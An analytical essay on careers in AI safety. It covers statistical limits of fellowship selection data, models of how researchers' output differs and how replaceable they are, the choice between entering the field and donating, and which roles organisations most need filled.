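MATS has mentor ratings only for people it admitted, which creates a problem statisticians call range restriction. A quality can matter a great deal among applicants and still seem irrelevant among fellows, because nearly all the fellows have a lot of it.

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the 5.5% with the highest scores. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to 0.16. If there are 60 fellows, the margin of error on that correlation is about ±0.25, so the programme would probably conclude that the test was useless.

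Selecting on several qualities at once hides even more of each quality's correlation with performance. Suppose coding skill and research judgement are independent, each has a correlation of 0.4 with performance, and the programme weights them equally. Anyone admitted with a mediocre coding score must have excellent judgement, and vice versa. Among those admitted, the correlation between coding and performance is only 0.09. It would be negative if the programme gave coding much more weight than it deserved.

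If MATS was giving the coding test the right weight in selection, we should expect a correlation of roughly zero among fellows. MATS instead treats the lack of correlation as significant evidence against using the test. The three correlations average about −0.09, which might mean that the test had too much weight but is also consistent with zero. Dropping the test could be a mistake, and the data on fellows can't show whether it would be.

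A comparison with an outside test has the same limitation. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the research streams and set applicants a five-hour research engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the overall application score and the task results of the 87 people who completed it. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, and MATS acknowledges that the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants.

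Psychologists have the same dispute about ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd cite two meta-analyses of largely the same data on mental ability tests. The correlation with job performance was 0.51 in one and 0.22 in the other, because they corrected differently for range restriction and unreliable measurement. If the higher figure is right, ability tests are among the best predictors available rather than one weak predictor among many.

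Following up rejected applicants would help a lot. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published any follow-up of the people they rejected, though all of them have application scores and contact details. This wouldn't need a survey, since whether a rejected applicant later works in AI safety or publishes research is often public. Comparing admitted and rejected applicants would still be imperfect, because admission itself helps people succeed.

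The audit also cites data that a researcher called LawrenceC collected on 60 junior AI safety researchers. One senior researcher had rated their promise on a ten-point scale and later reassessed them. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings moved by a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who turned out strongest were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ratings are one person's judgement, made partly from memory, but they suggest that even an experienced researcher can miss the best people at first.

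I'd guess that scores from a careful application process have a correlation of around 0.5 with later performance among everyone who applies, and so explain a quarter of the variance. An applicant at the 95th percentile of the scores should then expect to perform at about the 79th percentile. They would have a 30% chance of ending up in the top tenth, compared with 7% for an applicant with an exactly average score. This helps a programme choose among 2,200 applicants, but is much less useful to a single applicant, who still can't tell whether they will end up in the top tenth.

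### Is the 95th percentile worth several times the 80th?

80,000 Hours suggests that in fields such as research, it could be worth changing paths for a small improvement in relative fit. For example, it says that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make expected output several times higher. Whether that is true depends on how widely people differ in lasting ways.

If expected output is lognormal, the ratio between two people is

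exp(σ × (z₂ − z₁))

where z₁ and z₂ are their positions on the bell curve. The 80th percentile is at 0.84 and the 95th is at 1.64, a difference of 0.80. Among physicists, σ for Q is 0.46, so someone at the 95th percentile of Q can expect 1.4 times as many citations per paper as someone at the 80th.

Including differences in how many papers the physicists write raises σ to 0.85 and the ratio to 2.0. (The ratio would be 1.8 if high-Q physicists didn't tend to write more.) A threefold gain requires σ to be about 1.4. The top 1% would then produce 17% of the total, compared with about 7% for the physicists. For the smaller step from the 80th to the 90th percentile, the gain with the physicists' σ is just under 1.5-fold, and a threefold gain would require σ to be 2.5. The top 1% would then produce 57% of the total, a share closer to that for start-ups than to any in the scientific data.

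The most favourable scientific figure comes from citations in *Nature*. Under the power law that Daniel and Todd report for them, an author at the 95th percentile has 2.7 times as many citations as one at the 80th. This ratio compares actual citations, so some of the difference is luck.

These calculations also assume that people know their own percentile. In practice they can only predict it, and predicted output varies less than actual output. The table shows the gain from moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile of predicted output.

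| σ of lasting differences | If people know them exactly | If evidence explains half the variance | If evidence explains a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (Q alone, physicists) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 (Q and number of papers) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.37 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

For a field like physics, an improvement of 40% to 100% seems realistic, and "several times" is an exaggeration. That's still a large gain, because few people could raise their output by 40% by working harder, and the improvement may last a whole career. But it could easily be smaller than the difference in importance between two problems, so a person shouldn't leave an important field for a trivial one just to be at a higher percentile.

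Differences between researchers could well be larger in alignment than in physics. The physicists had all stayed in the profession for at least 20 years, while alignment has many newcomers, some of whom will turn out to be unsuited to it. Alignment also has no agreed foundation or standard set of problems, so researchers have to decide for themselves what is worth doing. If some are consistently better at this, the differences should be larger than in a field where a supervisor can assign a reasonable problem. If citations understate how much more valuable the best work is, the ratios above also understate how much researchers differ.

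There are also reasons to expect less dispersion. Fellowships and companies select heavily, so the people who do the work may be fairly similar. Much of the work is engineering in teams, where an average contributor can still be useful. Luck may be unusually important, because an agenda's success depends partly on the kind of AI that companies end up building. Luck would increase differences in results without making them more predictable.

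AI tools could narrow the gaps between researchers by helping weaker ones catch up, or widen them by multiplying the output of those with the best ideas. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for a change by comparing the same programmers before and after the release of ChatGPT. After they allowed for ageing, the weight of the lasting personal factor had changed by 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.23. A moderate change in either direction would fit this result. The data end in September 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since then.

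I'd guess that σ for lasting differences among people who try alignment research is between 0.8 and 1.5, though the evidence for both limits is poor. If a person can predict a quarter to a half of the variance, moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile would multiply their expected output by 1.4 to 2.3.

### Testing fit

Since forecasts from a CV are so weak, trying the work is usually better than reasoning about one's talent. As a first test, someone interested in empirical alignment could spend a weekend reproducing one result from a recent paper, then a few weeks on a small extension of it. Someone interested in theoretical or policy work could write a short critique of an argument and ask a person in the field whether it's any good. These tests also show whether someone likes the work enough to keep doing it, which an application score can't measure.

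A fellowship is a longer test. MATS offers a ten-week programme in autumn 2026 with a mentor, housing, a stipend of $5,000 a month and a research budget for computing. Ten weeks is about 4% of five years. So even if only the next five years count and the ten weeks produce nothing, the test is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of leading the person to work where they achieve twice as much. But most applicants won't get a place, so a fellowship shouldn't be the only test they plan.

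A record of several finished projects is probably the most informative signal. Lasting differences between physicists account for only 18% of the variation in the logarithm of one paper's citations, but 53% of the variation in its average over five papers and 82% over 20. Newcomers rarely have five papers and can't wait for citations, but they can do several small projects and have experienced researchers assess each one. These assessments are more useful if the researchers have supervised many people and say how the newcomer compares with them, because general encouragement is easy to give.

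References are a limited guide to research ability. MATS found that, of all types of reference, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. But they only modestly predicted ratings during the fellowship, and most of that relationship disappeared after accounting for other features of the application. Applicants without contacts in the field are at a disadvantage in selection, but their lack of contacts is weak evidence about how good their research would be.

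Rejections are also hard to interpret. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that programmes turn away near misses, people who need more skills first, people who applied to the wrong track and people who are unlikely to succeed even with more training. The stage of the rejection helps distinguish between them. At MATS, four out of five applicants who reached the final stage didn't get an offer, so being turned down there is only weak evidence of poor fit. Failing the first screen several times is stronger evidence. If the programme gives no reasons, it's worth asking for them.

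A simple model can help people decide whether to stop pursuing alignment research. Suppose 30% of people who try it are a good fit. A supervisor gives an encouraging verdict on 60% of projects by people who are a good fit, and on 30% of projects by everyone else. After one discouraging verdict, the chance that someone is a good fit falls from 30% to 20%. It falls to 12% after a second and 7% after a third. If the first verdict were encouraging instead, the chance would rise from 30% to 46%.

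Whether to continue at 20% or 12% depends on the alternative. If a person would achieve three times as much in alignment as in their next-best job if they were a good fit, and two-thirds as much if they weren't, alignment is the better choice when their chance of being a good fit is above 14%. They should then continue after the first discouraging verdict and stop after the second, unless another test would take very little time and effort. Someone with a better alternative should stop sooner.

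These verdicts have to be reasonably independent. Three rejections based on the same CV and references are closer to one test than to three, and so are three projects with a supervisor who dislikes the whole approach. It would be better to vary the type of project and the person judging it, and to decide beforehand how many attempts to make, because people who have already spent a year on something tend to find reasons to spend another.

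## Does a crowded field make entering it a worse bet?

Research fellowships are now the usual way into technical AI safety, and many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal accepts about 3% for its own fellowship and says similar programmes accept between 1 and 5%. MATS made offers to 126 people (5.7% of applicants) for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 fellows from 240 applications (5.8%). SPAR, another mentorship programme, accepted about 18% in a recent round, according to yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

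However, there are so many programmes that 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows were expected to finish one in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a similar estimate of about 2,000, plus around 300 fellows outside research. Anthropic alone has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

There are far fewer new jobs than fellowship places. McAleese's estimates imply that the field adds roughly 126 technical staff a year, which would mean at least 16 new fellows for every additional job. This ratio exaggerates the competition, because McAleese probably missed many people at AI companies, some openings replace people who leave, and some fellows are counted more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other. It preliminarily estimates that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety.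 That is encouraging, but most of them entered when cohorts were smaller.

### Replaceability

Someone who takes a job usually keeps another person from taking it, so their counterfactual impact is only the difference between the two people's work. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the work anyway. At MATS, mentors ranked 189 applicants and the programme made offers to 126 of them. The other 63 went on a waiting list, so if a fellow had dropped out, someone a mentor had already judged good enough could probably have taken the place.

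A large number of applicants doesn't always mean that a good replacement exists. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but only a few have what the employer wants, and that those few tend to get several offers. There is often a big gap between the best candidate and the second-best. Several fellowships have also admitted fewer people than they had room for. In such a programme, an additional good applicant displaces nobody. (80,000 Hours encourages people to enter the field, so it has some reason to emphasise the gap, but employers have described the same problem.)

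The gap between the best and second-best candidates depends on the tail of the quality distribution, and we can calculate it exactly in a simple case. Suppose one post attracts N applicants, including a newcomer called Ben. The employer can see how good everyone is and hires the best. The applicants don't know their own quality, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, so each has a 1/N chance of getting the post.

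Let M(N) be the expected quality of the best of N applicants. If Ben applies, the expected quality of the person hired rises from M(N − 1) to M(N). He makes no difference unless he gets the job, which happens with probability 1/N, so his expected gain over the person he displaces, if hired, is

N × [M(N) − M(N − 1)]

In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the expected quality of the best of N applicants is the average quality times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). The last applicant therefore raises the expected best by 1/N of the average. Multiplying that by N gives the winner's expected lead over the runner-up, which is exactly the average quality however many people apply. The lead stays the same because a bigger crowd improves the winner and the runner-up by the same expected amount.

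A Fréchet distribution has a power-law tail with exponent α. The best of N draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, multiplied by N^(1/α). So M(N) is N^(1/α) times the average, and the gain if hired is approximately

(1/α) × N^(1/α)

times the average. With 100 applicants, that is 5 averages if α is 2, and 1.5 if α is 3.

| Distribution of quality | Gain if hired, 100 applicants | Gain if hired, 1,000 applicants | Expected gain before applying, 100 applicants | Expected gain before applying, 1,000 applicants |
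|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Fréchet, α = 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Fréchet, α = 2 | 5 | 16 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Fréchet, α = 1.5 | 14 | 67 | 0.14 | 0.067 |

(All figures are multiples of the average applicant's quality.)

The last two columns matter more for someone deciding whether to apply. They show the gain if hired divided by N, which falls in every row as the crowd grows. When α is 2, beating 999 people instead of 99 is worth about three times as much but is only a tenth as likely. A heavy tail therefore slows the decline in the value of applying but doesn't reverse it.

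Heavy tails make replaceability less important. In the Fréchet case, the person hired is expected to produce N^(1/α) times the average, and ignoring the runner-up overstates their impact by a factor of α, which is only two when α is 2. In the exponential case with 100 applicants, the person hired is expected to produce 5.2 times the average, but the runner-up would have produced only one average less, so ignoring the runner-up overstates the impact more than fivefold.

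These figures leave out what each candidate would do without the job. If Ben displaces someone, his impact also includes the useful work that person does elsewhere, minus the work Ben gave up to take the job. The two cancel if they are equally valuable. If the displaced candidate moves to another alignment job and Ben would otherwise have worked on something unimportant, the table understates his impact.

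### A model of a mid-career engineer

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (MacKinlay, 2025) presents a more detailed model, built around Alice, an imaginary software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10% of her income. She is considering taking six months off without pay to apply for AI safety jobs. The model expresses everything in money, including the value of her work to the world.

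While she searches, Alice loses c dollars a year. She sends λ applications a year, and each has a probability p of success. A job is worth Δ dollars a year more to her than her present one, counting pay, donations and impact. With a discount rate of ρ, a permanent gain of Δ a year is worth Δ/ρ today, so she breaks even when λpΔ/ρ equals c, or

p = ρc / (λΔ)

The length of the sabbatical doesn't affect the result, because each month of searching is the same bet as the month before. For Alice, ρc/λ comes to about $690. Two applications a month and a discount rate of a third would give this figure, though such a high rate makes sense only if most of the value of her work comes in the next few years. She needs a 3.5% chance of success on each application if the new job is worth $20,000 a year more to her, and 0.7% if it is worth $100,000 more.

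Alice's bet can therefore be reasonable even though she will probably lose it, at a cost of $25,000. If each of her 12 applications has a 3.5% chance of success, she breaks even on average but has about a 66% chance of getting no offer in six months. The real probability of failure is higher, since an applicant who is wrong for one job is often wrong for the next.

MacKinlay then considered how many people like Alice the field should want. Her lost salary doesn't count as a loss to the field, because someone else keeps the money. The field loses only her donations of $18,000 a year, or about $9,000 over a failed six-month attempt, and it gets a larger pool to hire from. In a revised, heavy-tailed version of the model, the best pool for the field is about 11,600 applicants, but people keep entering until there are about 178,000. With thin tails, entering was never worthwhile for Alice once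 she counted only her gain over the person she displaced.

The 178,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. A failed attempt costs Alice $25,000 and the field only $9,000, and the model assumes the same benefit for both. She should therefore give up sooner than is best for the field, not later.

The opposite result seems to arise because the model treats Alice's chance on each application as about the same as her chance of being hired at all. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same 24 posts. On average, each has a 2.4% chance of getting a post, but only a 0.1% chance on each application. Giving everyone a 2.4% chance on each of 24 applications would produce 576 offers for 24 posts. If Alice makes 24 applications a year, correcting this reduces the private pool by a factor of at least 24, whatever the tail exponent. That leaves fewer than 7,500 people, which is below the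 number that is best for the field.

Too many people could still enter for a simpler reason, which MacKinlay also discusses. Applicants count the whole value of the job as their own impact. Suppose a single post is open and each attempt costs the field 5% of what an average applicant would produce in it. If α is 2, the best number of applicants is 100, but people who ignore replaceability keep applying until there are 400. If quality is exponential, the best number is 20, but they keep applying until there are just over 100. This seems a more realistic explanation for overcrowding, since few applicants estimate how good the runner-up will be.

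### What if employers can't tell who is best?

Both the simple derivation and MacKinlay's model assume that employers can judge every applicant's quality perfectly. They can't, and this matters a great deal when tails are heavy, because a field gains from a larger pool only if employers can recognise the exceptional people in it. If employers hired at random, an additional applicant would add nothing, however heavy the tail.

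The table below gives the expected gain over the displaced person when someone wins a post against 99 others. It uses lognormal distributions because they make imperfect selection easy to include. In the last column, the employer's scores explain a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of quality, which is roughly what a careful application process might achieve.

| Spread of quality among applicants | Employer always hires the best | Scores explain a quarter of the variance |
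|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.85, as for physicists' total citations | 1.8 averages | 0.4 averages |
| σ = 1.5 | 8.7 averages | 1.3 averages |

With realistic selection, the gain is not much larger under the heavier tail than under the exponential model. Most of the advantage of a heavy-tailed field disappears because the person who gets the offer is often not the best applicant, and neither is the person they displace.

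A bigger crowd could also make selection worse. MacKinlay leaves out the burden of reviewing applications, reasoning that overwhelmed employers stop reading. But an employer who stops reading may miss the best applicant, and reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applications have very little time for each one.

Nobody has measured the tail exponent (α) among people who apply to work on alignment, as MacKinlay accepts. In the earlier table, the gain if hired against 99 others rises from 1.5 to 14 times the average as α falls from 3 to 1.5, and the evidence from science makes either value of α plausible. The outputs of MacKinlay's model are similarly unstable. In the model's first version, one heavy-tailed case gave about 30,000 for the best pool and more than 400,000 for the actual one.

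The better conclusion from the model is that organisations should publish how many people apply and how many they accept at each stage, and record whether larger pools have led to better hires. MATS has the data to do both. It made offers to 6.4% of applicants who selected empirical research, 3.8% of those who selected policy and strategy, and 2.2% of those who selected computing infrastructure. Applicants could select several tracks, so these groups overlap. Such figures would help a person choosing where to apply much more than a general statement that the field needs talent.

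### The case for encouraging many people to try

tlevin (2022) argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that most people early in their careers who wanted to do good should try technical AI safety research for a few months. Perhaps 100 to 200 people did this research full time then. People often can't know whether they would be very good at something until they have tried it. If careers differ enormously in impact, they should start with the one that would matter most if they turned out to be excellent at it, and move on only when they have good evidence that they aren't suited to it. Instead, they tend to compare themselves with the most visible researchers and give up too early.

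tlevin withdrew the conclusion in May 2023, having come to think that governance was more tractable than it had seemed and alignment research less so. People without outstanding research talent should mostly try governance instead. But much of the reasoning still stood, and nothing in it depends on the field being small. What has changed since 2022 is the chance that someone who tries research and does well will find a job.

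The argument is much stronger for a student than for Alice. In a reply to tlevin, Benjamin Todd estimated that delaying a career by a year reduces its lifetime impact by 6.6%. He assumed a 5% annual chance that advanced AI makes all later work irrelevant, and productivity that grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level. At that rate, three months of exploration reduces lifetime impact by less than 2%, so it is worthwhile if there is a one-in-ten chance of finding a path that is 20% better. A student can often explore during a summer without giving up a salary.

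Experienced professionals may have more to offer AI safety than students, but they also lose more if they try to enter the field and fail. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience, who described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

Applying is a fairly small commitment compared with leaving a job. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Most applicants don't reach the later stages. If every applicant for the summer 2026 cohort had spent as long as yeedrag on each stage they reached, the total would have been around 25,000 hours, or just under 200 hours (about five weeks of work) per offer. That is a meaningful amount of time, but a small one if a fellowship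 changes what someone does for several years.

*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post by people who run such a programme, makes the same argument for individuals and provides a calculator. If an application takes ten hours and has a 3.5% chance of success, the expected time spent per place is 286 hours, so a person who would give up seven weeks of full-time work for the fellowship should apply. Programmes that benefit from applications have an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound if the applicant's chance is close to the average. Someone with almost no relevant experience could have a chance ten times lower, and a less selective programme would be a better start for them.

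The number of places can also grow with the number of applicants. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and acceptance rates across the field have probably been fairly stable as a result. If funders add places when they see more good applicants, people displace each other less than they would in the model with a fixed number of posts. Fellowships have kept up with applicants better than jobs have. MATS reported that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold.

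Encouraging everyone also has a downside, because rejection discourages people who should have continued. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* lists this as one of the points at which the field loses people, and one commenter adds that employers who get 300 to 500 applications for a post must turn away many people about as capable as the person they hire. Some of those people eventually take jobs elsewhere because they need work. A campaign that doubles applications without adding posts will increase these losses, and some of the people who leave will be better than some who stay.

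### Entering or donating

Someone with a good salary can also contribute by donating. MacKinlay concludes that this is usually the better option for a person like Alice, unless she has specific evidence that the tail is very heavy and that she is in it.

Suppose Alice already donates $18,000 a year and, if she didn't try to enter the field, would also donate the $25,000 her attempt costs. If she gets a job, she stays for five years and donates nothing. Entering does more good than donating only if the extra good she does, compared with the person she displaces, is worth more than the following amounts.

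| Alice's chance of being hired | Gain over the displaced person needed to match donating |
|---|---|
| 34% | $33,000 a year |
| 10% | $68,000 a year |
| 2% | $268,000 a year |

An organisation that pays a researcher $150,000 presumably thinks the work is worth at least that much. But this is the value of filling the post, and the person hired adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's. If the work is worth $200,000 a year and the runner-up would have been 80% as good, the gain is $40,000, which would justify the attempt at a 34% chance of success but not at 10%. The most direct way to estimate this gain is probably to ask employers how much they would pay to have their first choice instead of their second, although few would have a precise answer.

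The table also leaves out any donations Alice could have made if the new job pays less. MacKinlay puts her total financial loss at $78,000 a year, which presumably includes a lower salary. If she would have given all of that away, each figure in the table rises by $60,000. Most people wouldn't, so for them a lower salary is a personal sacrifice and not a loss to the field.

Some estimates of the value of direct work are much higher. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* multiplied estimates of the risk from AI, how much an additional researcher could reduce it and how likely it is that someone else would have done the work, and concluded that a person would have to donate about $5 million a year to do as much good as an early-career researcher. The replaceability estimate was a judgement call, and the author has since warned that other numbers in the calculation are probably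 wrong too. A larger problem with the comparison is that donations can fund AI safety research. If a researcher's work is worth $5 million a year but $200,000 is enough to employ another who is nearly as good, donating $200,000 does almost as much good as entering the field.

Donations are replaceable too, since another funder might have supported the same project. They also do less good when the field is short of suitable people or of staff to evaluate grants. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some promising projects go unfunded because they lack the time to assess them. An extra $18,000 might therefore achieve less than the amount suggests, though a donor who knows of a small project that the large funders have overlooked can avoid this problem.

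Nearly all of the difference between the rows of the table comes from the $25,000 Alice spends on trying. If she applied in the evenings and kept her job until she had an offer, she would need a gain of only about $18,000 a year to match her donations, whether her chance was 34% or 2%. MacKinlay therefore recommends applying for a few roles before resigning, and applying for a career transition grant, which would pay for some of the search. A rejection from a major funder would also be a reason for her to lower her estimate of her chances before she gives up a salary.

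## Which role should a person take when talent is unequal?

Besides researchers and donors, AI safety organisations need people to manage researchers, run operations, evaluate grants and protect computer systems. Someone who would be an average researcher may do more good in one of these roles. A good researcher may also do more good as a manager, if good managers are harder to find than good researchers.

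### Comparative advantage

Suppose a small organisation has one research post and one management post, and two people to fill them. In a year, Ana would produce 12 units of progress as the researcher or 6 as the manager. Ben would produce 3 in either post.

The organisation gets 15 units with Ana in research and Ben in management, and 9 with the roles swapped. Ben should manage even though he is no better than Ana at either job, because he gives up nothing by leaving research to her, while she would give up 6 units by managing. Economists call this comparative advantage.

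The textbook version of comparative advantage compares ratios because it deals with people or countries that divide their time between two different goods and trade them. Ratios can mislead when each person fills one full-time post and both kinds of output count towards the same goal. Suppose Ana would produce 12 units in research or 6 in management, and Ben would produce 3 in research or 1 in management. Ben is three times as productive in research as in management, while Ana is only twice as productive, so by the textbook rule Ben should do research. But Ana in research and Ben in management still gives 13 units, compared with 9 for the reverse. The right comparison is how many more units each person would produce in research than in management, which is 6 for Ana and 2 for Ben. With a heavy tail, a few people have very large differences, and these tend to determine who should do which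 job.

This reasoning works for someone who assigns both posts, but an individual controls only one of them, and roles can't be traded like goods. If Ben already has the research post and won't move, Ana can only manage or work elsewhere, so the 15 units aren't available to her.

Ana also doesn't know who else will apply. Suppose the management post would otherwise go to someone at Ben's level, so she adds 3 units by taking it. In research, she adds 9 if someone like Ben would otherwise get the post, but only 1 if a stranger who would produce 11 would get it. Research is the better choice unless she thinks the chance of such a strong rival is above 75%, which it could be in a field with many good research applicants.

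Motivation also affects output. Ana would have to dislike research enough to lose half her output before the organisation did better with her in management. Even if Ben produced nothing as a manager, the first arrangement would still be better, with 12 units against 9. But the organisation's higher output is a poor reason for Ben to accept a job he would hate. He would probably leave, and his employer would have to start again.

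### Supporting the most productive people

A manager's impact depends on who they manage. A manager who makes five researchers 20% more productive adds 1 unit if each of them produces 1, as much as hiring a sixth would. If one of the five produces 20 units and the others still produce 1 each, the same improvement adds 4.8 units.

Part of this gain comes from the second team being better. If a field's average output per researcher is fixed, a heavy tail doesn't raise the value of the average manager. For example, if 600 researchers produce 1 unit each on average and work in teams of five, managers who each raise their team's output by 20% add 1 unit on average, however unequal the researchers are. But if σ is 1.5, the top six researchers produce about 20 units each, and a manager with one of them on the team adds nearly six times as much as a manager with an ordinary team.

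A person considering a support role should care a lot about whose work they would support. Judging established researchers is easier than predicting which newcomers will excel, because established researchers have track records, though these are noisy.

Support can also do more than add 20%. If it doubled a leading researcher's speed, as Soares thought it might, it would be worth 20 units in this example. One of the people who ran MATS's 2024 interviews with employers, described below, estimated that a manager lets an organisation hire five to ten additional researchers and is responsible for about half of what they produce. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 researchers. This estimate holds only if suitable researchers are available and a lack of managers is keeping the organisation from hiring them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

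The most productive people should usually not become full-time managers. If the researcher who produces 20 units stopped doing research to manage the other four, she would have to make each of them six times as productive to compensate. Mentoring one day a week reduces her own output by 4 units, which is worthwhile if five junior researchers each gain more than 0.8 units. Mentoring therefore displaces the most research when the best researchers do it, even though they may have the most to teach.

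### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts people in technical AI safety into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and set new research agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda and decide what to try next. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to follow the research but contribute mainly by managing, communicating and coordinating. In 2024, MATS gave Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as examples of Connectors, and Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda as examples of Iterators. It acknowledged that few people fit one type exactly.

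The types come from interviews with employers, funders and researchers. John Teichman of MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025.

| | 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 31 | 23 |
| Scope | Technical AI safety | Mostly technical, with a few governance interviews |
| Greatest current demand | Iterators at most organisations, Amplifiers at those with 10 to 30 staff | Iterators, especially those who need little supervision |
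| Connectors | Few organisations wanted to hire one | Most technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Predictions | Pointed in different directions | Less demand for junior technical execution within two to five years |

Demand for Iterators is the most stable result. In 2024, many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That doesn't mean Connectors matter less, because a typical small organisation exists to pursue one Connector's idea and its founder has little use for a second. One reader compared the question to asking companies how many chief executives they need. Employers can report which posts they want to fill, but a good new agenda may be worth most outside any existing organisation. Teichman himself thinks producing people who set agendas may have higher expected value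 than producing more people to work on existing ones.

Many people also already wanted to be Connectors. One interviewee in 2024 complained that many "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas. It takes a long time to find out whether someone is an exception, because Connectors produce little at first and are usually identified through weeks of conversation with several experts. An Iterator can show useful results much sooner and may become a Connector later.

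MATS's scheme leaves some people out. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that research engineers deserved more attention because, without them, the team could not have extended sparse autoencoders to a commercial model. MATS replied that it counted most research engineers as Iterators. The interpretability team also said in 2024 that managers were the most important people it was trying to hire, although MATS had ranked Iterators first at the large AI companies.

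The predictions about Connectors deserve less weight than the statements about current vacancies. MATS Research had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up when a reader asked. Teichman's impression was that the three types were still useful, but that AI companies increasingly wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with very good judgement. Both rounds relied on organisations that MATS had selected, and the second summarised impressions and gave no counts for most findings.

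### Where are organisations short of people?

The main shortage is of people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so even organisations with money to spend can't take on many newcomers. Teichman found that they respond by hiring only people who need hardly any supervision. The AI safety training organisation BlueDot heard the same from more than ten hiring managers, whose greatest need was people who could own and lead work independently. The managers would accept a strong record elsewhere in place of years of AI safety experience if the candidate had thought seriously about the risks.

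Research managers are particularly hard to find. They plan projects, help people when they get stuck and give feedback, and someone can do this well without being an outstanding researcher. This makes the job a natural choice for someone like Ben, provided he is good with people.

Generalists, who run operations, finance, hiring and training programmes, are also scarce, at least at senior level. A good head of operations can let an organisation hire several more researchers. Some of these roles, such as accounting, need little knowledge of AI safety, so employers can recruit from the wider labour market. Programme managers and people who build the field need more context. Some employers think an experienced professional can acquire it in weeks, but others doubt this is possible without a lot of individual help.

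Eight interviews about generalist roles suggested that organisations experience the shortage very differently. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they fill each year are close to operations. A small, established research organisation had solved its problem by finding the right person through a referral. Most employers relied on personal connections, which may meet their own needs but lead them to overlook suitable candidates who know nobody in the field. A reported shortage could therefore be partly a failure by employers to recognise good people.

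The case for becoming a grantmaker resembles the case for managing. If 45 grantmakers distribute $300 million a year, each is responsible for nearly $7 million on average. A grantmaker who used that money 10% more effectively than their replacement would add as much as a donation of about $670,000. People disagree about whether a newcomer could do this. Careers advisers tend to recommend grantmaking only after years of experience in a subject, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving took the job straight after graduate school, and a colleague wrote that even junior staff could help develop its strategy for technical AI safety. Foundations have also been growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and it may be hard to grow faster without making worse decisions.

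Security specialists protect AI companies' models from theft and sabotage. In one analysis of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board, nearly half of the positions at AI companies required security skills, yet few programmes train people for this work. An experienced security engineer can fairly easily choose security over alignment research, because switching would mean giving up a rare skill to compete with thousands of research fellows. The choice is less clear for a student, because AI models are becoming very good at finding vulnerabilities and could change what human specialists do before the student qualifies.

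All these shortages are mainly of experienced people, so they are a good reason for a senior manager to consider AI safety but not for a recent graduate to apply for management posts. They also give an excellent researcher little reason to leave research. The people with the most reason to switch are those who could do either and have been aiming for research because it has more status in the field, better pay and an obvious series of fellowships leading into it.

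### What can AI agents already do?

The answer may change as AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) take over more research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

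These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents do 46% of the research. Part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

The benefit of delegating to an agent depends on its success rate and on the person who checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the task themselves if the attempt fails. Delegating saves about 11 minutes per task at a success rate of 23%, and 53 minutes at 46%. These savings assume that the person can recognise a failure. Someone who can't will pass on wrong results more than half the time at either rate.

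TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that work that looked complete sometimes needed substantial correction. Teichman's interviewees thought this problem gave senior engineers an advantage, because they notice when code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite.

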